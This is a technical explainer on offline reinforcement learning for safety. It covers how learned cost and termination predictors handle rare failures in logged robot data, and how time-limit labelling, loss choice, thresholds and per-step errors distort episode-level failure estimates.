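# Learning to predict rare constraint violations and episode-ending failures from logged data

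## What do cost and termination predictors learn from logged data?

Offline safety evaluation is the attempt to predict how often a robot, vehicle or program would fail under a new rule of behaviour, using logged data, a fixed record of how it behaved under an old rule, without running new trials. It is a problem in offline reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning that learns to make sequences of decisions from existing data, and it arises wherever a failed trial could hurt someone or wreck the machine. A common approach is to train a simulator on the log and run the new rule inside it. The simulator has to predict how the machine moves, when a step breaks a safety constraint and when the episode ends, but the log may hold very few examples of constraint violations or episode endings.

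### A million steps and 50 falls

A two-legged walking robot, for example, might have a log of one million steps. Each step records the state (joint angles, speeds, and the height and tilt of the torso), the action (the motor torques) and the next state. An episode is one walk, from a standing start to the end of the recording, and the operators stop every walk that reaches 1,000 steps. The robot stayed on its feet for all 1,000 steps in 975 episodes and fell in the other 50, after 500 steps on average. The base rate, meaning the share of steps with a failure, is therefore 1 in 20,000. This set-up resembles Walker2d, a simulated robot that researchers often use as a test. In the version that the Farama Foundation documents, an episode terminates when the height or angle of the torso leaves a healthy range, and otherwise stops at 1,000 steps.

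Failure steps are scarce even in logs where most episodes fail. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) used simulated navigation data in which 3,113 of 3,442 trajectories contained a violation. After Younger cut each trajectory at its first violation, about one step in 370 was a violation.

A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The logging policy produced the log, and the target policy is the one whose safety is in question. The usual formal frame for the question is the constrained Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each step brings a reward r, here the distance covered, and a cost signal c, here 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. The aim is to find a policy π that solves

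$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le b,$$

where b is the permitted cost and the discount factor γ, a number just below 1, gives later steps less weight. Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, set b to zero, which rules out any violation.

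When a fall ends the episode and γ equals 1, the expected cost is the probability of a fall, because each episode's total cost is either 0 or 1. Discounting makes the two differ because later falls count less. With γ = 0.99, a fall at step 500 adds less than 0.01 to the discounted cost, even though it damages the robot as much as an early fall.

### From the log to a safety estimate

A world model is a learned simulator, a function fitted to the logged data that predicts the next state from the current state and action. Xue and colleagues, for example, fit theirs by minimising the squared distance between predicted and recorded next states. Safety work also requires a cost predictor, which estimates the cost signal, and a termination predictor, which estimates the probability that the episode ends at the current step. Together, these three functions can be used to evaluate a new policy.

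1. Take a starting state from the log.
2. Let the target policy choose an action.
3. Predict the next state with the world model.
4. Query the cost predictor and the termination predictor.
5. Draw a random number to decide whether the episode ends. If it continues, go back to step 2 from the predicted state. If it ends, or has reached a maximum length, add up its costs.
6. Repeat many times and average.

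Each pass through steps 1 to 5 produces one rollout. Some systems skip the random draw and multiply everything later by the predicted probability of continuing, which gives the same average with less noise.

How many rollouts does the average need? Goodall and Belardinelli (2023), in *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration*, answer with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on the error of averages. The estimated probability lies within ε of the true one, with confidence 1 − δ, if the number of rollouts m satisfies

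$$m \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

Their system uses 512 rollouts, for which the formula bounds the sampling error at 6 percentage points with 95 per cent confidence. The actual sampling error is smaller for rare events, about 2 points if the robot falls in 5 per cent of episodes. But the proof assumes that the rollouts follow the true dynamics, and running more of them does not reduce errors in the predictors. *World Models* (2026), a survey, warns that these errors compound rapidly once a simulated trajectory leaves the region that the data cover.

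### Two losses and three designs

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduces DreamerV3, a world model that includes a termination predictor. The model compresses each observation into a short code and keeps a running summary of what came before. Small neural networks use both to predict the reward, the observation itself and a continuation flag, which is 1 if the episode goes on and 0 if it ends. The probability of termination is one minus the predicted probability of continuing. DreamerV3 normally gathers new experience while it trains, but these networks can also be trained on a log alone.

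Hafner and colleagues fit the continue predictor by logistic regression. The network outputs a number u, the function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) turns it into a probability p between 0 and 1, and training minimises the cross-entropy loss. With y = 1 for a step on which the episode ends and y = 0 for all others, the loss is

$$L_{\text{CE}} = -\,y \ln p \;-\; (1-y)\ln(1-p).$$

The loss enters a sum with the prediction errors for reward and observation, all at equal weight.

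DreamerV3 has no cost predictor. Goodall and Belardinelli added one to its predecessor, DreamerV2, for two Atari games. Their purpose was shielding: before each action the system runs rollouts, and if too many of them look unsafe it hands control to a cautious backup policy. The cost predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution, and its training target is 0 in a safe state and a constant C in a violating one. For a Gaussian of fixed width, the most likely fit is the one with the smallest squared error,

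$$L_{\text{SE}} = (\hat{c} - c)^2.$$

A separate binary classifier learns to recognise violating states. Its target is the discount factor γ in safe states and 0 in violating ones, so the system treats a violation as the end of the episode when it adds up future costs. This keeps the estimated future cost at or below C, the cost of one violation.

Goodall and Belardinelli chose the Gaussian form so that the predictor could spread its uncertainty about a violation over several consecutive states. However, this can cause their safety rule to miss a probable violation. The rule counts a rollout as safe if its discounted cost stays below the cost of a single violation at the last possible step, about 0.97C with their settings. This is exact when every predicted cost is either 0 or C. But if the predictor spreads a probable violation over three steps at 0.3C each, the total is about 0.9C and the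 rollout counts as safe. The shield still reduced the number of violations during training from 11,726 to 8,579 in the game Assault and from 15,697 to 4,889 in Seaquest, in one training run per game. Even the shielded agents therefore had thousands of violations to learn from, while the robot's log has 50.

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) uses a third design. It sorts numeric cost values into discrete bins on a logarithmic scale and trains an ensemble of cost models on them with a cross-entropy loss.

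Cross-entropy and squared error both favor the true probability, but they penalize predictions near zero very differently. Suppose the true probability of a fall in some state is q and the predictor outputs p. The slope of the expected cross-entropy with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), and that of the expected squared error is 2(p − q). Both are zero only at p = q, so with unlimited data either loss leads to the right probability. On the robot's log, a predictor that outputs 0 at every step has a total squared error of 50, one for each fall. A predictor that always outputs the correct base rate of 1 in 20,000 has a total of 49.9975. The two squared errors are almost equal, even though the first predictor implies that the robot never falls and the second that it falls in about one of every twenty walks. Cross-entropy is infinite for the first predictor and about 545 for the second.

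### Hazard, survival and calibration

The quantity that a safety estimate needs at each step is the hazard: the probability that a failure occurs at the next step, given that none has occurred so far. If $h_t$ is the hazard at step t, the probability of getting through n steps without a failure, the survival probability, is the product

$$S_n = (1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n).$$

The probability of at least one failure is 1 − S_n. If the robot's hazard were 1 in 20,000 at every step, it would survive a 1,000-step walk with probability 0.951 and fall in 4.9 per cent of such walks, which matches the 50 falls in 1,025 episodes. The hazard is actually tiny in a steady gait and large in a stumble, and the predictor has to learn where it is large. Because S_n is a product over steps, small errors in the predicted hazard can compound into a large error in the predicted probability of failure for an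 episode.

A termination predictor estimates the failure hazard only if every termination in the log is a failure. If episodes also end when the robot reaches a goal, the predictor outputs the probability of falling plus the probability of reaching the goal, and the cost predictor has to distinguish the two.

Rollouts use the numerical values of these outputs, so the values have to be accurate. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among all steps to which a calibrated predictor assigns a fall probability of 1 in 1,000, about one in 1,000 ends in a fall. A predictor can rank states perfectly by risk and still give probabilities that are all ten times too high. It would work for an alarm with an adjustable threshold, but it would greatly overestimate how often the robot falls.

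### Four ways a recording can end

Everything so far assumes that the labels are correct, but labels for the end of an episode often aren't. A recording of the robot can stop because the robot fell, reached its goal, or ran out of time, or because a person stepped in.

| End of the recording | Cost | Termination | Truncation | What the log reveals about failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | 1 | yes | no | It happened at this step |
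| Arrival at the goal | 0 | yes | no | None happened before the task was over |
| Time limit | 0 | no | yes | None so far, later steps unknown |
| Human intervention | 0 | no | yes | None so far, though one may have been imminent |

The middle columns follow *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024), a paper on the standard software interface for reinforcement learning. Termination depends on the state the agent has reached, and covers success as well as failure. Truncation means that the episode could have continued but somebody decided to stop it. For a safety estimate, a truncated episode is censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome could occur. The 975 full-length walks are evidence of 975,000 steps without a fall, but they provide no evidence about what would have happened at step 1,001.

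Interventions are the more misleading kind of censoring. Xue and colleagues describe operators who stop a robot just before a collision, so the final state looks safe even though inertia would have carried the robot into the obstacle.

Many logs don't distinguish these cases. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* shows that before version 0.26, Gym, the forerunner of Gymnasium, returned a single flag, "done", which was true for either kind of ending. Newer formats keep two flags. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues, 2026), a library for sharing such datasets, stores the two separately for every episode. d3rlpy's *Create Your Dataset*, a guide to the offline learning library, gives the example of a four-legged robot whose walk has no natural end, so the user marks the last logged step as a timeout.

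Termination and truncation flags do not cover every case. The Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* lists a robot going out of bounds as an example of truncation, but for many safety questions leaving the permitted area is the violation, and only a separate cost signal can record that. The same page counts a time limit as a termination when it is part of the task, as in a race of fixed length, provided that the state includes the remaining time. Selecting which episodes to keep can also remove one kind of ending from the data altogether. Cherepanov, Kachaev and colleagues (2026) released 22,500 demonstrations of robot manipulation in *MIKASA-Robo-VLA*, keeping only successful ones. A termination predictor could learn from these demonstrations when a task is complete, but they contain no examples of failure.

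### A time limit in the wrong column

Now suppose the robot's log has only a "done" flag, and an engineer trains the termination predictor on it. Positive labels rise from 50 to 1,025, of which 975, or 95 per cent, are false. The robot's posture at step 1,000 is no different from its posture at step 400, so a predictor whose only input is posture can do no better than assign a small chance of ending to every ordinary stride. The average predicted probability of termination rises from 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 1,000.

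The damage from this labelling mistake depends on how the engineer uses the termination predictor's output. If engineers treat it as the probability of falling at each step, they will estimate that 64 per cent of 1,000-step walks end in a fall, when the true figure is 4.9 per cent. If they instead count falls with a correct cost predictor and use the termination predictor only to stop rollouts, the estimate is too low, at about 3.1 per cent, because rollouts stop before many of the falls can happen.

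*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) shows that the false termination probability also depends on the policy that collected the data. If an agent stays in one state for an entire episode of T steps, the termination probability there appears to be 1/T, but if it always leaves that state at once, the probability appears to be zero. Most of the false endings therefore occur in the states where the logging policy spends most of its time, which for a good walker are the safest ones. A model with memory, or with an observation such as distance walked, can partly infer the elapsed time and place the false endings near the time limit. That would hardly help with a target policy that walks faster, because it would reach the same distance earlier and the model would predict the false ending there.

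The mistake also distorts estimates of what lies beyond the end of a rollout. Many methods learn a value function V, an estimate of all future reward or cost from a state onwards, by fitting it to the target

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s'),$$

where s' is the next state and d is 1 at a termination. The factor (1 − d) is correct for a fall, because nothing follows it. With the old "done" flag in the place of d, it also erases the future after every time limit. For reward this makes good states look poor. For cost, with c in the place of r, it makes a robot that is about to topple at step 1,000 look perfectly safe.

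Handling time limits correctly measurably changes learned behaviour. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged hopper in 200-step episodes, keeping V in the target at the time limit, and it learned to keep going for at least a million steps. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also found that treating time limits as non-terminal significantly improved performance, especially for the simulated robots that reach the limit most often. These experiments measured performance rather than the accuracy of failure predictions, but the labelling error is the same.

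The opposite error, recording a real fall as a truncation, is rarer and at least as harmful. It removes one of the 50 positive examples and trains the value function as if the robot kept walking after it hit the ground. A log can also omit a fall when every flag is correct. When Pardo and colleagues gave the hopper access to the remaining time, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. The episode would have ended in a fall if it had run a little longer, but a log of that policy could show an ordinary time limit and a cost of zero.

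## How much does a small error per step change the estimate for a whole episode?

A predictor trained on correct labels still gets the hazard slightly wrong at most steps. The estimate for a rollout combines up to a thousand of these predictions, so an error too small to notice at one step can change whether a policy looks safe.

### From one step to a thousand

The probability of a failure within H steps is one minus the survival probability:

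$$F_H = 1 - \prod_{t=1}^{H}(1-h_t).$$

Suppose the hazard is 0.001 at every step, twenty times the walking robot's average, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps. The robot survives the whole episode with probability 0.999^1000, or 0.368, so it fails in 63 per cent of episodes. The table shows how the estimated failure rate changes when the predicted hazard is wrong by a factor of two. The last column gives the expected reward over 1,000 steps if the robot earns one point per step.

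| Hazard used in the rollout | Failure within 100 steps | Failure within 1,000 steps | Failure within 10,000 steps | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (correct) | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% | 632 |
| 0.0005 (halved) | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | 787 |
| 0.002 (doubled) | 18% | 86% | over 99.9% | 432 |
| 0 (episode ends only if the prediction exceeds 0.5) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1,000 |

The last row could come from a perfect predictor that outputs 0.001 at every step. A program that ends the rollout only when the prediction is above 0.5 would then never end one, yet it would match the log on 99.9 per cent of steps. Ending the rollout at random, with the predicted probability, avoids this problem. A cut-off is harmless only where the state almost determines the outcome, so that predictions are close to 0 or 1.

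For small hazards, ln(1 − h) is close to −h, which turns the product into a sum:

$$F_H \approx 1 - e^{-\Lambda}, \qquad \Lambda = \sum_{t=1}^{H} h_t.$$

If every predicted hazard is wrong by the same factor, Λ is wrong by that factor too. In short episodes, halving the predicted hazard roughly halves the predicted number of failures. In very long episodes, nearly every robot is predicted to fail either way, and the error changes only the predicted average time to failure, which rises from 1,000 steps to 2,000 when the hazard is halved. The shift in percentage points is largest around Λ = 1, as in the 1,000-step example. The walking robot has Λ = 0.05, so a factor of two changes its estimate from 4.9 per cent to 2.5 or 9.5 per cent.

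For a robot that rarely fails, adding a small constant to every predicted hazard can distort the episode estimate more than multiplying the hazards by a wrong factor. Adding 1 in 10,000 to each of the walking robot's predicted hazards triples Λ and raises the estimate from 4.9 to 14 per cent. Giving failures extra weight in training can inflate the predictions on ordinary steps in a similar way.

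The formula applies to one episode at a time. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps, and half of them carry no risk while the other half have a hazard of 0.002 at every step. The average hazard at the first step is 0.001, and 43 per cent of episodes fail. Applying the formula to that average would give an estimate of 63 per cent.

### Points earned after the fall

The expected reward in the table follows from the same survival probabilities. The robot earns the point for a step only if it is still on its feet when the step begins, so its expected total is

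$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}(1-h)^t = \frac{1-(1-h)^H}{h} \approx 632.$$

A model that never ends an episode gives an estimate of 1,000 points, which is 58 per cent too high. This kind of reward is common. For instance, the simulated one-legged Hopper receives a fixed reward for every step in which it stays healthy, according to the Farama Foundation.

The error can also reverse a comparison between two policies. Suppose a slow gait earns one point per step and never falls, while a fast gait earns 1.5 points per step but has a 0.001 chance of falling at each step, which ends the episode. If episodes last at most 1,000 steps, the slow gait earns 1,000 points and the fast one averages about 948. A model that leaves out falls would estimate 1,500 points for the fast gait and wrongly rank it first.

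Discounting makes the problem look smaller because rewards beyond the first few hundred steps, which many robots never reach, hardly count. With γ = 0.99 and one point per step, the true discounted reward is about 91, and the model without endings gives 100. Termination reduces the weight of later rewards just as a discount factor does. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) therefore builds a learned termination probability into the discount factor. It studies episodes cut short by an outside observer, such as a passenger who interrupts a self-driving car out of discomfort.

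### Cost errors in both directions

A missed failure can make the cost estimate too low or too high, depending on how the task assigns cost to failures. If a fall has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, the true expected cost in the example is 0.632, but a model that misses every fall gives an estimate of 0.

If the cost predictor is right but the termination predictor misses falls, the estimate is too high. The rollout continues after each fall and keeps adding 0.001 per step, which comes to 1.0 over 1,000 steps, the same total as if every episode ended in a fall. If the simulated robot instead stays on the ground and the cost predictor assigns a cost of 1 to every step it lies there, the expected cost is about 368.

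Some costs accrue at every step, such as motor wear or time spent near people. At one unit per step, the true expected cost is 632, but a model without endings predicts 1,000. Many tasks have both a running cost of c per step and an extra cost of C for a fall. The true expected total is then 632c + 0.632C, while a model that never predicts a fall gives 1,000c. This is too high when C is below about 582c and too low when C is above it. When C is about 582c, the total is right even though the model misses every fall, so engineers need to check the number of predicted failures separately from the total cost.

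A running cost is a poor measure of safety even when every prediction is correct. Doubling the hazard lowers the expected running cost from 632 to 432, because the robot breaks sooner and accumulates cost over fewer steps. The more dangerous policy therefore has the lower expected cost unless the fall is assigned a cost at least as large as that of the steps it cuts off.

### The DERAIL test

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) presents small diagnostic tasks for algorithms that learn from human demonstrations or preferences. Two of them isolate this dependence on sign, each with three states and a limit of ten steps. The agent can move back and forth between two of the states until time runs out, or step into the third, which ends the episode. Every reward is +1 in EarlyTerm+ and −1 in EarlyTerm−, so the best policy stays to the end in EarlyTerm+ and leaves as early as it can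 in EarlyTerm−.

Many implementations of imitation learning wrongly fix the value of the terminal state at zero. This makes ending the episode look bad when the learned rewards for other states are mostly positive, and good when they are mostly negative. Freire and colleagues tested three implementations of GAIL, a method that learns a reward by training a classifier to tell the agent's behaviour from an expert's. Two of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm+ but did worse than random choice in EarlyTerm−, although the expert demonstrations showed when to end the episode. The third had the opposite bias. A method that learns from comparisons between behaviours ended anywhere from random to expert level, because it compared only segments of equal length and so did not account for early endings.

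These algorithms learn rewards and policies, so the results do not measure errors in world models. But the task shows how a world model that fails to predict the end of an episode would affect the estimate. If the model kept giving the same reward after the agent left, every policy would score +10 in one version of the task and −10 in the other, whether the agent stayed or left.

The sign of the reward also matters on larger tasks. In *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward*, Kobayashi (2023) trained agents to balance a simulated double pendulum, adding a constant to the reward to make it always positive or always negative. The learning algorithm assigned zero value to everything after an ending. One algorithm scored 8,662 on average with positive rewards but only 35.5 with negative ones, because dropping the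 pendulum at once ended the penalties. When Kobayashi deliberately set the value after an ending too low, the scores rose to 9,358 and 8,132. The low value helps an agent learn to balance, but it would add error to a safety estimate, because the correct value after a final failure is zero.

### How benchmarks hid the problem

Much of the published work on offline world models avoids this error because researchers supplied the termination rule by hand. *MBPO*, the method introduced in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), trains a policy partly on short rollouts from a learned model that predicts only the next state and the reward. *MOPO* (2020) adapted the method to logged data and kept the same two outputs. Two of the three simulated robots in its main benchmark, Hopper and Walker2d, can fall and end the episode early, so something outside the learned model had to detect the falls.

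*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) reports that earlier model-based methods, including MOPO, used hard-coded termination functions taken from the target environment. For Hopper, the Farama Foundation's default rule ends the episode when the torso height drops to 0.7 or below, or when the torso angle leaves the range from −0.2 to 0.2. Because this rule is applied to each predicted state, it can end a rollout even if the log contains no falls.

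A hand-written rule is a sound choice when engineers define failure by a measured quantity, because they can run the same check on the real machine. The rule still depends on accurate state predictions near the threshold. There may be no formula for a collision with an object that the sensors miss, or for an operator's decision to step in. Jackson and colleagues kept the hard-coded functions to make their results comparable with earlier ones, but called the assumption "limiting and unrealistic" and urged researchers to drop it in later work.

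Short rollouts made the problem even harder to notice. In *When to Trust Your Model*, the best schedule for Hopper lengthened rollouts from one step to 15. At a hazard of 0.001 per step, a robot fails in only about 1.5 per cent of 15-step rollouts, so a model that misses every failure is wrong about very few rollouts. Rollouts of 200 steps were still accurate but trained worse policies, and rollouts of 500 steps were too inaccurate to be useful. The benchmarks also score the finished policy in the original simulator, so an error in the model's failure probability goes unnoticed unless it makes the policy worse.

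A safety estimate for a 1,000-step episode needs either full-length rollouts or a learned value function. If rollouts stop after 15 steps, the value function has to estimate what happens in the remaining 985. *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) shows how the value function can fail. Some states are reachable only at the last step of a short rollout, so training uses their values as targets but never corrects them, and the errors can spread to all other states. When the learned model was replaced with the exact simulator, a leading method's score on one Walker2d dataset fell from 87.7 to 7.2. The method's penalty for model uncertainty had been suppressing these errors by accident, and the penalty is zero when the model is exact. The experiments concern reward, but a cost value function trained on the same short rollouts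 would have the same uncorrected states.

### Learned endings in recent offline methods

*Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) already uses a learned termination predictor for this purpose. It estimates the value of a target policy from logged data, and for robots that can fall, it adds a yes-or-no termination variable to its world model.

Methods from 2025 and 2026 handle termination differently. Jackson and colleagues kept the hand-written rule, while *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* (2026) generates a termination indicator with each future state and tries to avoid pairings of the two that never occur in the data. Even outside the offline setting, some published methods lack a termination predictor. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had to add one to existing methods before comparing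 them on tasks that can end early.

The failure predictor matters more in longer rollouts. Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work*, trained walking policies for real robots on rollouts of 100 steps, over which a hazard of 0.001 per step adds up to a 9.5 per cent chance of failure. They model failures explicitly and end unsafe rollouts when one occurs. With one million training steps, their four-legged robot scored 0.82 when all the data was simulated, 0.91 when 200,000 steps came from the real robot, and 0.59 when 600,000 did. They attribute the drop to the narrow range of the real recordings, which lacked risky behaviour such as failures. The experiment changed the training data for the whole world model, so it does not show how much of the drop came from failures the model missed.

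In *FaST*, Campa, Das and Das (2026) describe a system that generates artificial training data from a log, one step at a time, and predicts when each episode ends. In their walking datasets, an episode ends when the state crosses a fixed threshold, and in some of these datasets fewer than 1 per cent of steps are endings. They predict endings with an ensemble of 50 decision trees, which suits sharp thresholds, and give the rare endings extra weight in training. They then choose the cut-off on the output so that the generated data contain the same share of endings as the log, because a fixed cut-off of 0.5 can reduce that share to 0 per cent. Matching the share does not guarantee that the endings fall on the right steps.

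The recorded final steps are also unreliable as training examples. Campa and colleagues note that the log pairs the state before a fall with the starting posture of the next episode, and they exclude these steps when they train the next-state model. That model therefore has no examples of a completed fall. The tree classifier is trained on these steps, so it may partly learn to detect resets, which are absent from the next-state model's training data. Agents trained on the generated data scored about as well as agents trained on data from a slower generator. But each step is generated separately, so these scores do not test whether the classifier's errors would add up over a 1,000-step episode.

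## Why do learned models miss rare failures?

When a logistic regression with an intercept is fitted without any penalty on its coefficients, its predicted probabilities over the training data sum to exactly the number of failures in that data. If the data contain only 50 falls in a million steps, the probabilities sum to 50, so the rarity of falls does not make this simple predictor predict too few in total.

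### Fifty falls recorded, fifty predicted

Logistic regression, which also fits DreamerV3's continue predictor, turns a number u into a probability p for each step. In its simplest form, u is a weighted sum of the step's features:

$$u_i = \alpha + \beta^\top x_i.$$

Here x_i lists the features of step i, such as torso tilt and speed, β holds one weight per feature, and the intercept α shifts all predictions together. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to u_i is p_i − y_i, where y_i is 1 for a fall and 0 otherwise. At the best fit, the slopes with respect to α and β are zero. This gives the likelihood equation, which Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, writes as

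$$\sum_{i}(y_i-p_i)\begin{pmatrix}1\\ x_i\end{pmatrix}=0.$$

The top row comes from the intercept and reduces to Σp_i = Σy_i, so the predicted probabilities on the robot's log sum to 50. Each feature adds a similar equation. For example, if a feature marks the steps with a strongly tilted torso, the predictions for those steps sum to the number of falls among them.

A neural network with a logistic output usually has an intercept in its last layer, so if training reaches a minimum of the unpenalised log loss, its predicted probabilities sum to the number of failures in the training data. The same is true of a network with a linear output layer trained on squared error.

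However, a useless model can still predict the correct total number of failures. A model that assigns a probability of 1 in 20,000 to every step predicts 50 falls in a million steps, but it gives a stumble the same probability as a steady stride. The total is also guaranteed to be correct only for the steps in the log, and the fitted coefficients are biased when failures are few.

### When the exact step is uncertain

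Suppose a robot has tripped and will certainly hit the ground within the next w steps, each equally likely. A predictor trained with squared error could put a spike of 1 on one step, predict 0 throughout, or spread the probability evenly at 1/w per step. A spike on the wrong step costs 2, because the predictor is wrong by 1 at the step it chose and again at the step of the fall. Predicting 0 costs 1. The even spread costs

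$$\Big(1-\frac1w\Big)^2+(w-1)\frac{1}{w^2}=1-\frac1w.$$

| Window w | Spike on a guessed step (average) | Zero throughout | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 1.00 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 steps | 1.60 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 20 steps | 1.90 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 100 steps | 1.98 | 1 | 0.99 |

The even spread always has the lowest loss, and its predictions sum to one fall, as the total-count result requires. But its loss is only 1/w lower than that of predicting zero at every step, so with a wide window squared error pushes predictions away from zero only weakly. Cross-entropy pushes them away much more strongly. For a 20-step window, the even spread has a cross-entropy loss of about 4.0, compared with 9.9 for predicting 1 in 20,000 at every step.

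Other losses make the model underpredict even when they are fully minimized. Under absolute error, the even spread has a loss of 2(1 − 1/w), so the best prediction is zero for any window longer than two steps. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) trains its cost predictors with a loss that squares small errors and takes the absolute value of large ones. If such a loss switches over at an error of 0.1, the best prediction for a rare 0-or-1 cost is about a tenth of the true probability. If it switches at 1, the best prediction is the true probability.

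Compressing large values with a logarithm has a similar effect. If a cost of 300 occurs with probability 0.1 and the cost is otherwise zero, a model trained with squared error on ln(1 + cost) predicts about 0.8 after converting back to the original scale, but the true average is 30. Hafner and colleagues apply such a transform to observations, but they predict rewards as a distribution over bins, trained with cross-entropy, which can represent the average correctly.

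### DreamSmooth and its tests

Researchers first examined this problem closely for rewards. In *DreamSmooth*, Lee, Abbeel and Lee (2023) trained DreamerV3 on four simulated tasks with infrequent rewards, including a robot desk, an earth-moving machine and the survival game Crafter, and found that its reward predictor missed most of these rewards. They suggested that squared error was the cause, because predicting a reward one step early or late gives a larger error than predicting none. But spreading the predicted reward evenly over the likely steps gives a smaller squared error than either, and DreamerV3's reward predictor doesn't use squared error. Some of the misses may have been spread-out predictions. In Crafter, Lee and colleagues counted a reward as detected only if the prediction exceeded half its value at the exact step, so a prediction spread evenly over three steps would count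 as a miss.

Their remedy replaces each recorded reward with a weighted average of it and its neighbours, which spreads a reward of 1 over nearby steps while keeping the total at 1. With this smoothing, detection improved for 15 of the 19 Crafter achievements that agents reached. The test also became easier, because a prediction had to exceed only half the smoothed reward. For an isolated reward of 1 and their Gaussian weights with a standard deviation of three steps, that lowers the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.07. But agents trained on smoothed rewards also scored higher on the other three tasks, so the easier test does not fully explain the gain.

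Lee and colleagues also tested other explanations:

- **Class imbalance.** In half of the draws, they sampled a training sequence that contained an infrequent reward. On the robot desk, agents did better than the baseline but learned more slowly than with smoothing, so scarcity explained only part of the problem.
- **Model size.** Enlarging the reward network from four layers of 768 units to six layers of 1,280 made almost no difference.
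- **Loss function.** Reward prediction remained difficult with absolute and squared error, and absolute error made the agents much worse.

Better detection did not always produce better behaviour. In Crafter, the system scored lower with symmetric smoothing than it did unmodified. Lee and colleagues suspected that false positives were the cause, because a symmetric average trains the model to predict a reward before it arrives. When they compared one-sided averages, spreading each reward only over later steps worked best. Spreading it only over earlier steps did worse and produced more false positives.

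These experiments studied rewards, not costs. The timing calculation applies directly to costs, because predicting a cost of 1 at an uncertain step is the same problem. The false-positive results are more worrying for costs, since a small false hazard on ordinary steps adds up over a 1,000-step episode.

The smoothing method needs changes if a failure ends the episode. Spreading the cost over five steps from the failure onwards would leave only one fifth of it, because the other four steps don't exist. The Gaussian version extends the final value past the end of the episode, so a cost of 1 on the last step would count as about 1.75.

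Later evidence on smoothing is mixed. *SLOPE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) applied Gaussian smoothing to robot manipulation tasks that give a reward only on success, and found no significant gain over the unsmoothed rewards. The paper measured task success rather than detection, so the predictor may have improved without helping the agent.

### Thresholds and rounding

A cut-off of 0.5 removed the constant hazard of 0.001 in the earlier example, but it also removes every fall whose probability the model spreads over three or more steps.

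*Synthetic Experience Replay* (2023) describes a related difficulty in generating training data with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples. The model generates the state, action, reward, next state and termination flag of each step together. The flag is hard to model because it is binary while the other values are continuous. It is especially hard in logs of expert behaviour, where early endings are rare. In one Walker2d dataset, about one step in a million is an early ending.

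The paper scales the continuous values to a standard deviation of 1, leaves the flag unscaled and rounds the generated flag at 0.5. Scaling the flag too would have been awkward, because at that base rate its standard deviation is 0.001 and each real ending would become a value of about 1,000. But the unscaled flag contributes almost nothing to the variation the model has to reproduce.

Rounding can also create false endings. If the generated flags for safe steps scatter around 0 with normally distributed noise and a standard deviation of 0.125, about 32 in every million exceed 0.5, while the same million steps contain only one real ending. At a standard deviation of 0.1, there is about one false ending in 3.5 million steps. Rounding worked well enough for training agents, which was the paper's purpose, but a safety estimate would need a separate check on the number of endings.

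Sometimes no cut-off would separate failures from successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a released robot world model that outputs a value for how well a manipulation task will go. They altered the actions in successful demonstrations, ran them in simulation to see which ones failed, and compared the model's values with the outcomes. On one set of tasks, the value was above 0.5 for 79 per cent of the failures. On another, it was above 0.5 for only 2.5 per cent of the failures, but also for only 0.3 per cent of the successes. In both sets, the chance that a random success received a higher value than a random failure was close to one half, so moving the cut-off would only have exchanged missed failures for false alarms.

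### Penalties and unfinished training

The total-count result assumes that the model is fitted without a penalty and that its training loss has reached the minimum. Neural network training often violates both assumptions, and the model may then predict too many failures or too few.

A common penalty adds (λ/2) times the sum of squared coefficients to the average loss. Consider a model with only an intercept. If the penalty includes the intercept, the best prediction satisfies

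$$p=\bar y-\lambda\alpha,$$

where ȳ is the base rate. For rare failures α is strongly negative, so the penalty raises the prediction. On the robot's log, λ = 0.00001 increases the predicted total from 50 falls to about 139.

If the penalty doesn't apply to the intercept, the predicted total stays at 50 falls, but the individual predictions shrink towards the average. Suppose all 50 falls happened in 500 stumbling steps, a true risk of 1 in 10, and the penalty halves the predicted risk for a stumble to 1 in 20. The model then predicts 25 falls in stumbles and spreads the other 25 over the safe steps. For a target policy that stumbles ten times as often, the model would predict about 275 falls per million steps, when the true number is 500.

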